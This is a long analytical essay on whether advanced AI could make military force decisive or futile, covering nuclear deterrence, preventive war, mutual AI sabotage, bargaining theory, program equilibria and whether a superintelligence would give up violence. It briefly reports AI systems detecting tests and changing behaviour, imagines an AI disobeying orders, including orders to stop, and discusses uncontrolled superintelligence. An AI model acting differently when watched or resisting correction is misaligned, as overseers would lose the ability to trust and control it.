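Fearon's first point is that thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an attack that nobody could rehearse on the real target. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, they would all work only 37% of the time. A real plan would have backups, but the planners could not test how well those worked either. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could give a leader a reliable estimate of the odds of success.

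Some information is also impossible to obtain. If a general chooses a submarine's route by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will reveal the result in advance. By Fearon's account, the RAND analyst Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing from theoretical computer science that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer, because the defender can keep adding decoys.

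Most of Fearon's argument is about how the threatened state would respond. It could keep bombers in the air, hide warheads in deep bunkers, or move its submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where an enemy navy can't follow. It could further isolate its command systems from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. An attack that disabled communications would probably do so only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

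A state facing a very good missile defence could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence. A desperate government could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Fearon points out that smugglers get large quantities of drugs past the authorities, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

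He concludes that a state with much better AI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, the stronger side would usually win an intense conflict between great powers. Now such a conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, much as Schelling described, and the weaker side can win if it cares more. Even very rapid economic growth from AI would do little to change this.

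Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly concluded in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AI, because a leader would need to be extremely confident of success before attempting a disarming strike. They also warned that governments might respond dangerously if they feared losing their deterrents.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can judge this. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That seems a fair warning against confidence about a true superintelligence, but it isn't a reason to expect one to succeed at any particular task. Even a far more intelligent opponent couldn't predict Fearon's coin toss unless it could see the coin or influence the general. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control leaders' minds.

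In practice, armed forces can be slow to adopt Fearon's remedies, as the US Air Force was in the 1950s. The remedies could also make accidental war more likely. Missiles that need no contact after launch are harder to jam, but nobody can call them back. Bombs hidden in foreign cities would be hard to guard, and their discovery could start the war they were supposed to prevent. A state might therefore preserve its ability to retaliate and still face a higher annual risk of nuclear war.

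### When a false belief is enough

A government might attack because it wrongly believes it is about to lose its deterrent. The military strategist Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks stability depends more on what leaders expect AI to do than on what it can do. Suppose China's leaders believe American AI will be able to disarm them within a year. American officials may know this is impossible, but they would have trouble proving it without revealing how their systems work.

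Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack on these grounds is unlikely, because a leader would rarely see enough to gain. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides may overestimate their own strength. If one side has secretly hacked the other, both could expect to win. A weaker state might respond by handing some launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

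### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use these fears to argue against an American race to superintelligence. People who favour a race usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care about their own survival. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have good reason to attack it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of limiting the war.

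A state could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what it was building, if it could keep the project secret, or if the rivals expected to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman reply that the first case contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed, that so large a project could hardly stay secret, and that the United States might lose a close race. Even for the winning country, an AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be very dangerous if people lost control of it. If they kept control, whoever ran it might have enough power to end democracy at home.

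They therefore think the states are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. The table gives invented values for how good each outcome is for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 1 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

With these numbers, the state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than 4, and the state would do better to race no matter what its rival did. The right choice therefore depends heavily on how bad it would be to win. A government that was confident it could control superintelligence and trusted itself with the power might think it was in a prisoner's dilemma.

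The argument exposes a tension in the case for racing, but it doesn't prove that a race would cause a war, because governments may differ in how well they understand AI. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. An American government could therefore believe, without contradiction, that it saw the danger more clearly than China did.

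Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is possible but doubtful. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nobody knows whether an attack could eliminate a rival's AI programme. The leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan makes the danger worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the United States and China could already fight over it.

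### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use the threat of sabotage to keep one another from seeking AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded. The rivals could begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave this way and recommend that they make the arrangement more stable.

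For this to work, a state must be able to detect its rival's progress, recognise when the rival has gone too far, damage the project badly enough to matter, and do so without starting a larger war. Critics have raised objections to all four. David Abecassis made many of them in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. Wildeford and Delaney made others in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which builds partly on "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" (2025), a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr that questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

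Radar and satellites can usually detect a missile attack, but AI progress is less visible. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a state could put data centres underground or spread the work over many sites. A rival that could see the buildings might still not know what the AI inside could do. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that large AI projects still need enormous concentrations of computing power, which states can monitor. The commenter suggests that governments could agree to keep their computing centralised and disclose how they use it.

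Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He thinks such a project would take months to produce a superintelligence, and other states could notice and disrupt it in that time. According to MIRI, that would leave very little margin for error. The same models that write ordinary software can help with AI research, and a company can automate a little more of the work each month without any obvious moment when it crosses the line. Developers can also make a model much more capable after its main training.

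According to the reply on Wildeford and Delaney's page, governments can clarify their red lines over time by talking to each other. Delaney adds that vague limits sometimes deter. For example, Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that uncertainty encourages caution. Abecassis would prefer an earlier limit, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the amount of computing power in one place. That would be much easier to monitor but would delay useful AI.

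Sabotage may slow a project without stopping it. If an attacker corrupts a model during training, the developers can often return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Abecassis took part in exercises that simulated an AI race between the United States and China. Sabotage often slowed both sides, but he never saw it halt AI development, even when players used missiles. These exercises are weak evidence because they reflect their designers' assumptions. The American and Israeli war with Iran is a real case in which attackers did heavy damage without ending the programme they targeted.

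But a delay may be enough if it keeps one state from getting far ahead. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. Delaney mentions that a state could also plant hidden flaws in a rival's AI, or just claim to have done so, and make the rival's military afraid to rely on it.

Escalation seems the most serious problem. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threats of sabotage would not be credible. Abecassis argues that if sabotage only causes delays, a state will need to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Defenders answer that a gradual series of attacks gives the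 other side chances to back down. Governments could also build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

A covert attack may also fail as a warning. If a data centre burns down and nobody can tell why, its owner may not realise that a foreign government wants the project to stop. But an attacker that admits responsibility invites retaliation. Threatening a project that is already running is also compellence, which has a much worse record than deterrence.

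Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered several critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one country could get far enough ahead to dominate the others, since China seemed only months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a country that fully automated its AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. They also argued that its rivals would not trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully. These arguments explain why a state might want to sabotage a rival, but they don't show that the sabotage would work or stay limited.

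Delaney later put numbers on the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, and a 60% chance that, if so, it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If both happened, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These figures are personal judgements, and they don't cover how long the arrangement would last, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to work for decades.

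### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disagree in the volume by Kreps and colleagues about the pace of AI development. Kreps thinks the years before artificial general intelligence arrives will be the most dangerous, because governments will know it is coming but won't be able to tell how far their rivals have got. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. A longer period of uncertainty leaves more chances for a mistake.

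Kreps also expects the finished technology to help. An AI system might predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, or warn a president that sanctions would have effects he had not considered. If rival governments used similar models, they might make similar predictions. She admits that such systems could make the same error in several capitals, and that leaders might trust them too much.

Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners. He notes that AI companies once held some models back for many months, but by 2025 the outside tests they reported lasted only days or weeks. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that a conflict is well under way before leaders understand it. The superpowers took many years to develop hotlines and other ways of managing nuclear crises. AI could change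 the balance of power within weeks or months, before anyone had developed similar safeguards.

Kreps's case for speed depends on governments being able to observe one another's progress. She wants published test results and ways to track computing power, but she acknowledges that a state may gain by hiding its work while others disclose theirs. A fierce race would make hiding more tempting. Published tests may also be less informative than they look, since Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Kreps seems right that uncertainty is dangerous, but Brundage has the better argument about how a race would affect it.

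The choice may be less stark than it sounds, because Brundage also wants rival powers to verify each other's conduct. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control could provide this verification. Civilian and military AI often look identical, so inspectors would have to examine valuable commercial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That may be true of a single enormous government project, but much less likely if companies build superintelligence by steadily improving the products they already sell.

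### What this does to the claim about force

If AI did let one state disarm all its rivals, that would count against the claim that force cannot guarantee security, at least for the state that had the AI. Its weapons could again protect its people by defeating an enemy before the enemy could hurt them. Lasting security would depend on the state keeping its lead and controlling its own AI. Everyone else would be safe only if that state chose to leave them alone.

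If Fearon is right, retaliation survives, and AI adds to the existing risk that the threats states still depend on will eventually fail. If the annual risk of nuclear war were 0.3% but rose to 1.5% during a ten-year AI race, the chance of a war in that decade would rise from about 3% to 14%. Even if the annual risk then fell back to 0.3%, the chance of getting through a century without a nuclear war would be about 66%, compared with 74% without the race.

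The second possibility seems more likely as long as nuclear powers have time to adapt. AI would then be one more way for deterrence to fail, and the main reasons to think that force cannot guarantee lasting stability would still be the older dangers of accident, misjudgement and deliberate risk-taking.

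## If war is wasteful, would greater intelligence end it?

A war is wasteful if some settlement would have left both sides better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that governments can fail to reach such a settlement without being foolish. Greater intelligence should therefore end wars that are caused only by foolishness, but not necessarily all wasteful wars.

### The bargaining range

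Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take the whole prize. Whoever won, A would lose a and B would lose b from the fighting itself. On average, A would get p − a from a war and B would get 1 − p − b.

Suppose a settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − a, and B prefers it if x is less than p + b. Any division between those limits is better than war for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

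If p is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. War would give A 0.5 on average and B 0.3. War is wasteful in the sense that fighting destroys the remaining 0.2, which is also the width of the range. Even if A holds only 0.3 of the province today and is right that war would improve its position, both sides would do better by agreeing to give A 0.6 than by fighting.

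The result needs the fairly mild assumptions that the prize is divisible and that the leaders do not enjoy fighting or gambling for its own sake. (Fearon thinks few leaders have been such gamblers, though Hitler may have been one.) The costs are relative to the stakes, so a country with little to gain from winning has a high value of a even if few of its soldiers would die. The absence of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they choose to fight when a deal would leave both better off.

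Force still matters very much in this model. If A builds a larger army and raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, the range becomes 0.7 to 0.9, and A can get a better settlement without fighting. Two perfectly rational governments might never fight and still divide everything according to what would happen if they did. A very intelligent leader who saw that war was wasteful would therefore have a good reason to keep an army.

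### When both sides expect to do well

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.7, B thinks A's chance is 0.4, and war would again cost each of them 0.1. A will accept no less than 0.6 and B will offer no more than 0.5. No deal is possible if their estimates differ by more than the combined costs of war, and here they differ by 0.3 while the costs total 0.2.

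Something like this happened before Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff estimated that Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how much their own army had improved.

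People can disagree in this way because war is complicated and they reason differently from the same facts, or because each side has secrets. Fearon argues that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so better reasoning ought to remove any disagreement that doesn't come from secrets.

Better analysis could prevent many wars. If leaders disagreed about their relative strength mainly because they kept secrets, a leader who met unexpectedly firm resistance should have concluded that his opponent was probably stronger than he had thought. Fearon did not know of a clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often changed their minds about how willing an opponent was to fight. This suggests that much of the disagreement about who would win has come from errors of judgement, which better analysis could correct.

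Secrets are harder to deal with. Japan would have liked Russia to know how strong Japan was, but Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. AI may also create new secrets. Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflict between AI systems and people, and expects disagreements about strength to be especially likely in such conflicts.

### Why clever opponents still bluff

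A government may know its opponent's strength but not how much the opponent minds fighting. Suppose both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6 and that war would reduce A's payoff by 0.1. A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would reduce B's payoff by 0.3, and a 40% chance that it would do so by only 0.1.

Assume B gives in when giving in and fighting are equally good for it. If A demands 0.7, B will give in whether its costs are high or low. If A demands 0.9, B will give in if its costs are high and fight if they are low, in which case A gets 0.5 from the war. On average the larger demand brings A 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. A therefore does better by demanding 0.9, which creates a 40% risk of war without either side making a mistake.

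A could ask B for its cost of war, but B would say 0.1 whether or not that was true. Fearon proves that when B can lie without penalty, its statements will normally change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. For example, in July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

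To be believed, a government has to do something it would not do if it were bluffing, such as mobilising its army or staking its reputation. Such actions can themselves lead to war. To show that it is hard to subdue, a small nation may even fight a war it expects to lose, as Fearon suggests the Finns and the Chechens did.

Greater intelligence would help A estimate B's costs, but it would also help B hide them. In 2017 Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em. It bluffed, because a player who never bluffs reveals the strength of every hand. Better players bluff more skilfully, and we have no reason to expect them to stop bluffing.

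If A alone became much more intelligent, it might be able to see B's costs exactly. It would then demand 0.9 when they were high and 0.7 when they were low. B would give in each time and there would be no war, but A would take everything the two sides saved by not fighting. A superintelligence that could read human leaders this well might bring peace on terms they would not much like.

### When better information brings war closer

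In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the American political scientist Robert Powell doubted that secrets and bluffing could explain some of the worst wars. He pointed out that after a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

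In the 1930s Britain and France were unsure what Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British government became more confident that it understood him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really meant to annex land in the east. By Powell's account, Britain fought because it had learned what kind of opponent it faced, which suggests that it might have fought sooner with better information.

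### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two governments can agree on all the facts and still go to war if one of them will later have both the reason and the power to break any deal. This is a commitment problem, which often arises when power is shifting.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both. A would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.1 tomorrow, and a war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. Fighting today is therefore worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A.

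If A keeps the peace, B can offer it at most the whole of today's prize. Tomorrow B will be strong and will fight rather than give A more than 0.2 (0.1 + 0.1). Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, so A attacks today. This is a preventive war, and it happens even though both sides know every number.

Both would rather give A 0.7 on each day than fight. A would get 1.4 in total instead of the 1.3 it expects from a war, and B would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But by tomorrow B could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would not keep a promise that left it with 0.3. A knows this, so it would not trust the promise.

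If A's chance fell only to 0.3, B would concede up to 0.4 tomorrow. Peace could then be worth up to 1.4 to A, and the two sides could reach a deal. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the change exceeds what peace would save. In the example, waiting a day raises what B can secure by force by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, while avoiding the war saves only 0.2.

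Better foresight makes this problem worse. If A cared only about today's prize, it would choose a settlement worth up to 0.8 over a war worth 0.6. It attacks because it can see what will happen tomorrow. The argument holds even if A does not fear an attack. As Fearon notes, a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not use its future strength to press Austria in the Balkans, but no one could have enforced that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but he thinks it made Germany more willing to risk war.

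Commitment problems can take other forms too:

- **Striking first.** Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. With costs of 0.1 each, A will keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.65, and B only if A gets no more than 0.55. Any deal in between is better for both than a war they start at the same moment, but at least one of them would gain by breaking it. Fearon thinks this rarely causes a war alone, because states have often lived at peace for years with the same weapons.
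- **Land that brings power.** In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more. The Winter War followed, although both sides would have preferred to avoid it.
- **Prizes that cannot be split.** Two princes can't each have half a throne. But if A would win a war with probability 0.6, the two sides could draw lots at the same odds. A could then expect 0.6 instead of 0.5, and B could expect 0.4 instead of 0.3. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is getting the loser to accept the draw.

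Powell also describes how a state might start a war because peace is expensive. Suppose A has to spend 0.02 a year on an army to deter B, but would expect to lose 0.3 in a war that ended the threat for good, counting the risk of defeat. If the threat would last more than 15 years, A would lose less by fighting. More intelligent governments might find less expensive ways to defend themselves or to fight.

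Intelligence can help in some of these cases. A clever negotiator might persuade B to give up some of its future strength, so that A no longer had a reason to attack. European states once did something similar when they let a rival gain territory to balance their own gains. AI could also make it easier to check that B had kept its word. But A would discover a broken promise only after B had broken it, and by then B may be too strong to stop.

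### Leaders who do not pay

Fearon's model treats each state as a single person, but the people who order wars rarely die in them. He set this aside in his article, though he considered it very important in practice.

If A's leader escapes all the costs of a war, a is zero for him, and the range in the first example narrows from 0.5–0.7 to 0.6–0.7, so a deal is still possible. He would prefer war to every deal B would accept only if he gained more from the fighting itself than B would lose by it. If war would keep him in power and he valued that at 0.15, he would refuse anything below 0.75, and B would concede at most 0.7.

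A more intelligent leader in this position would still choose war, and an AI adviser that faithfully served his interests would recommend it. The remedy would have to be political, such as making it easier for the people harmed by the war to remove him.

None of these causes helps much in predicting when a particular war will begin, because governments nearly always have secrets and can never be certain that others will keep their promises. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came down heads. If he is right, even a superintelligence might be better at reducing the number of wars than at predicting the next one.

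### Programs that can read each other

AI systems might be able to make promises that governments cannot, because one program can read another's code, while nobody can directly inspect a government's intentions.

Suppose A and B face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to attack, and both would rather hold back together than fight. The table gives invented values, with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
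|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A makes a binding promise to hold back no matter what, B will attack and get 4. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment can produce cooperation in this game. Each side's promise has to depend on what the other has promised.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how programs could do this. Each side submits a program to make its choice, and each program can compare its own text with the other's. Suppose both sides submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. The texts match, so both hold back and get 3. If B submits any other program, A's program will attack, and B can get no more than 1. Neither side can gain by switching programs, even though they play only once.

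This is a program equilibrium, meaning a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only its own. A program equilibrium doesn't guarantee cooperation. If B submits a program that always attacks, A can do no better than attack too, so a pair of programs that always attack is also an equilibrium.

The same device could solve the earlier problem of shifting power. Today B would submit a program that gave A 0.7 on both days, and A's program would read it and keep the peace. But this works only if A knows that B can't replace its program overnight.

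Tennenholtz's program is fragile, because one extra space in the text would make two friendly programs attack each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove that both programs cooperate.

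Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) offers a simpler method. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent would do to it. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but the chain stops after about 20 levels on average. The last simulated program cooperates and every level above copies it, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always attacks, Oesterheld's program attacks 95% of the time. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) shows that programs which simulate each other cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can unless they also share a source of random numbers.

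Programs might also make it safer to share secrets. In "Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure" (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton describe programs that reveal private information only if the other side is bound to respond in a certain way. In 1904, for example, a Japanese program could have shown Japan's war plans to a Russian program that was already bound to use them only to work out a fair settlement, and to delete them if the talks failed. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such programs can agree without a mediator on a settlement that wastes nothing.

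These results are about short programs in simple games. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* argues that revealing source code may be impractical, and governments would surely hesitate to show a rival the code that controlled their weapons. Today's leading AI systems also consist mostly of huge sets of learned numbers, and nobody can reliably predict what a system will do by reading them. Even a perfectly readable program would give a rival little assurance if a general could switch it off and give the orders himself.

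### The same device can make threats

If AI systems could make binding promises, they could make binding threats just as easily. Rendall and colleagues expect that binding commitments could help coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation.

The cooperation in Tennenholtz's game already depends on a threat, because each program attacks if the other differs from it. He proves that programs like these can sustain any possible result that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst to it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that minimum is 1. So two programs could be in equilibrium with A always holding back and B attacking 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 to A and 3.6 to B. This outcome is stable only because B would attack every time if A did anything else, which would leave A with at most 1.

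A side that can bind itself also has a reason to do so first, because whoever commits first gets nearly all of what both sides gain by avoiding war. In the original bargaining example, both sides preferred any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Suppose A is the first to commit irrevocably to fight unless it gets 0.69. B can then keep 0.31 or expect 0.3 from a war, so it gives in. If B had committed first, it could have demanded 0.49 for itself and left A with 0.51.

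But if both commit at the same time, A demands 0.69 and B demands 0.49. These demands add up to 1.18, so they fight a war that neither wanted and neither can call off, even though each knows exactly how strong the other is.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem in 2019. Schelling had pointed out long before that a negotiator can gain by limiting his own options. Kokotajlo worried that agents able to predict one another might rush to make commitments before thinking them through. An agent that stops to study its opponent may discover that the opponent has already committed, and then its best choice is to give in, so it might do better not to look. The agents most capable of careful thought could therefore have reason to act hastily and remain deliberately ignorant.

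An agent could try to protect itself by committing to ignore any commitment an opponent makes to exploit it. That would deter some threats. But the opponent could likewise commit to ignoring the agent's policy, and each would then have a reason to commit first.

In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more modest remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, a change in the rules that leaves no one worse off, however the parties' representatives would have bargained. Suppose A and B each let a program negotiate for them, and agree that if the programs' demands clash, they will draw lots instead of fighting, with the same odds as in a war. After a clash, A could then expect 0.6 instead of 0.5, and B 0.4 instead of 0.3.

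If the programs bargained on the basis that a clash would lead only to a lottery, they might make tougher demands, so the owners instruct them to bargain exactly as if it would still mean war. The programs then reach the same agreements and clash in the same cases as before, but the clashes destroy nothing. Even without predicting how the negotiations will go, the owners know that neither can expect to lose by the change.

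Each owner would be tempted to tell its own program the truth so that the program could hold out for more, and the other side would have to be able to read the program well enough to notice. The loser of the lottery would also have to hand over the prize, which raises the same commitment problem that made war possible between governments.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) showed that rational players may choose to adopt something like this without first agreeing on a particular scheme. The players' programs can renegotiate after a clash, and under fairly mild assumptions each player can count on at least what it would get in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The guarantee is valuable when even that worst outcome is much better than a fight, but it may add almost nothing when A and B divide a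 province, because A's worst acceptable peace gives it barely more than the 0.5 it could already expect from war.

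## Would a superintelligence itself give up violence?

Programs that can read each other's code might avoid some wars, but one program could also use binding threats to take most of what they save by not fighting. So whether a superintelligence would be peaceful depends on what it wants as well as how well it reasons. The futility argument assumes that a superintelligence would see the limits of force and stop using it.

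### The case for a peaceful superintelligence

In The Diary of CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), Mo Gawdat argues that a superintelligent AI would avoid mass killing because such killing wastes lives, money and energy. He appeals to what he calls the minimum energy principle. The universe tends towards disorder and intelligence brings order to it, and he thinks more intelligent beings do this with less waste. If the AI's owners ordered it to wipe out most of humanity, he expects it would eventually conclude that this was the wrong objective.

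Gawdat predicts 12 to 15 years of dystopia and more war before peace, while very capable AI still takes orders from "stupid leaders". He expects those leaders to gradually hand their decisions to AI, because a country that refused would lose to one that didn't. He thinks a single AI will eventually govern the whole world, so part of the peace he predicts would come from having no rivals left to fight.

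Stanisław Lem imagined a similar change of heart in *Golem XIV* (1981). The American armed forces spend a fortune on ever more intelligent strategic computers. One of them announces that geopolitics is trivial compared with ontology, the study of what exists, and that universal disarmament is the best guarantee of peace. Another, Golem XIV, takes no interest in American military doctrine, even when the army threatens to dismantle it. It is eventually moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on the limits of the human mind.

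Golem gives up strategy because other subjects interest it more, and it shows little affection for people. If a real AI were peaceful for the same reason, people would be safe only as long as they had nothing it wanted.

Others argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover that violence is wrong. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay, claims that any system able to improve itself must recognise value as reliably as it recognises efficient shapes, and would therefore preserve humanity. Hexagonal honeycomb cells use less wax than square ones, but this has no bearing on whether killing is wrong.

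The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), gives a better version of the argument before arguing against it. In this version, intelligent people tend to be better at reasoning and learning, so they should also be better at reasoning about morality. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, because many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues or relatives. Two German winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

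### Judging, refusing and refraining

This case combines three predictions, some of which could be true while others are false. A superintelligence might judge that a war between two countries was wasteful, refuse to fight that war for its owners, or refrain from using force for its own ends.

A superintelligence would probably judge many wars wasteful, since people can often see this themselves. But Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto opposed a war with the United States and then planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. An AI that obeyed its government might likewise explain why a war was a mistake and then fight it very well.

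An AI that refused an order to attack would be putting its own judgement above its orders, as Golem does. That would be welcome if the order was to bomb a city. But the same AI might also ignore an order to stop, so people who want to keep control of AI have a reason to make it obedient.

Refusing to fight for others doesn't make someone a pacifist. In 1917 many Russian soldiers stopped fighting Germany because they no longer cared about the tsar's war. Some of them soon fought in the civil war, for causes they did care about.

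Gawdat's argument from waste fails at the first judgement, because something is wasteful only in relation to a goal. Suppose an AI wants a valley for solar panels. Persuading the inhabitants to leave would take 20 units of resources, moving them by force would take 10, and killing them would take 3. If the AI cares only about solar panels, the least wasteful choice is to kill them. Their deaths count as a waste only if it values their lives. In Gawdat's own example of nature creating abundance, tigers eat the weakest deer in a forest, which may be efficient for the forest but harms those deer.

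He has conceded much of this elsewhere. In an earlier interview, The Diary of a CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, he blamed the world's problems on "limited intelligence" but said more intelligence would be good if it had our interests in mind. He told Info-Tech Research Group that intelligence is "not inherently good or inherently bad". If so, a peaceful superintelligence would need the right goals as well as more intelligence.

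Gawdat doesn't reject all threats. He told The Diary of a CEO that nine nuclear powers provide enough deterrence, and that a country can keep its people safe by warning others that it has nuclear weapons. He objects to fighting and to the cost of armies, but the peace he describes still relies on nuclear threats that could eventually fail.

### Can a mind know that killing is wrong and not care?

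Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard reply to the moral argument. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In his best-known example, a superintelligence wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything into paperclips, including people.

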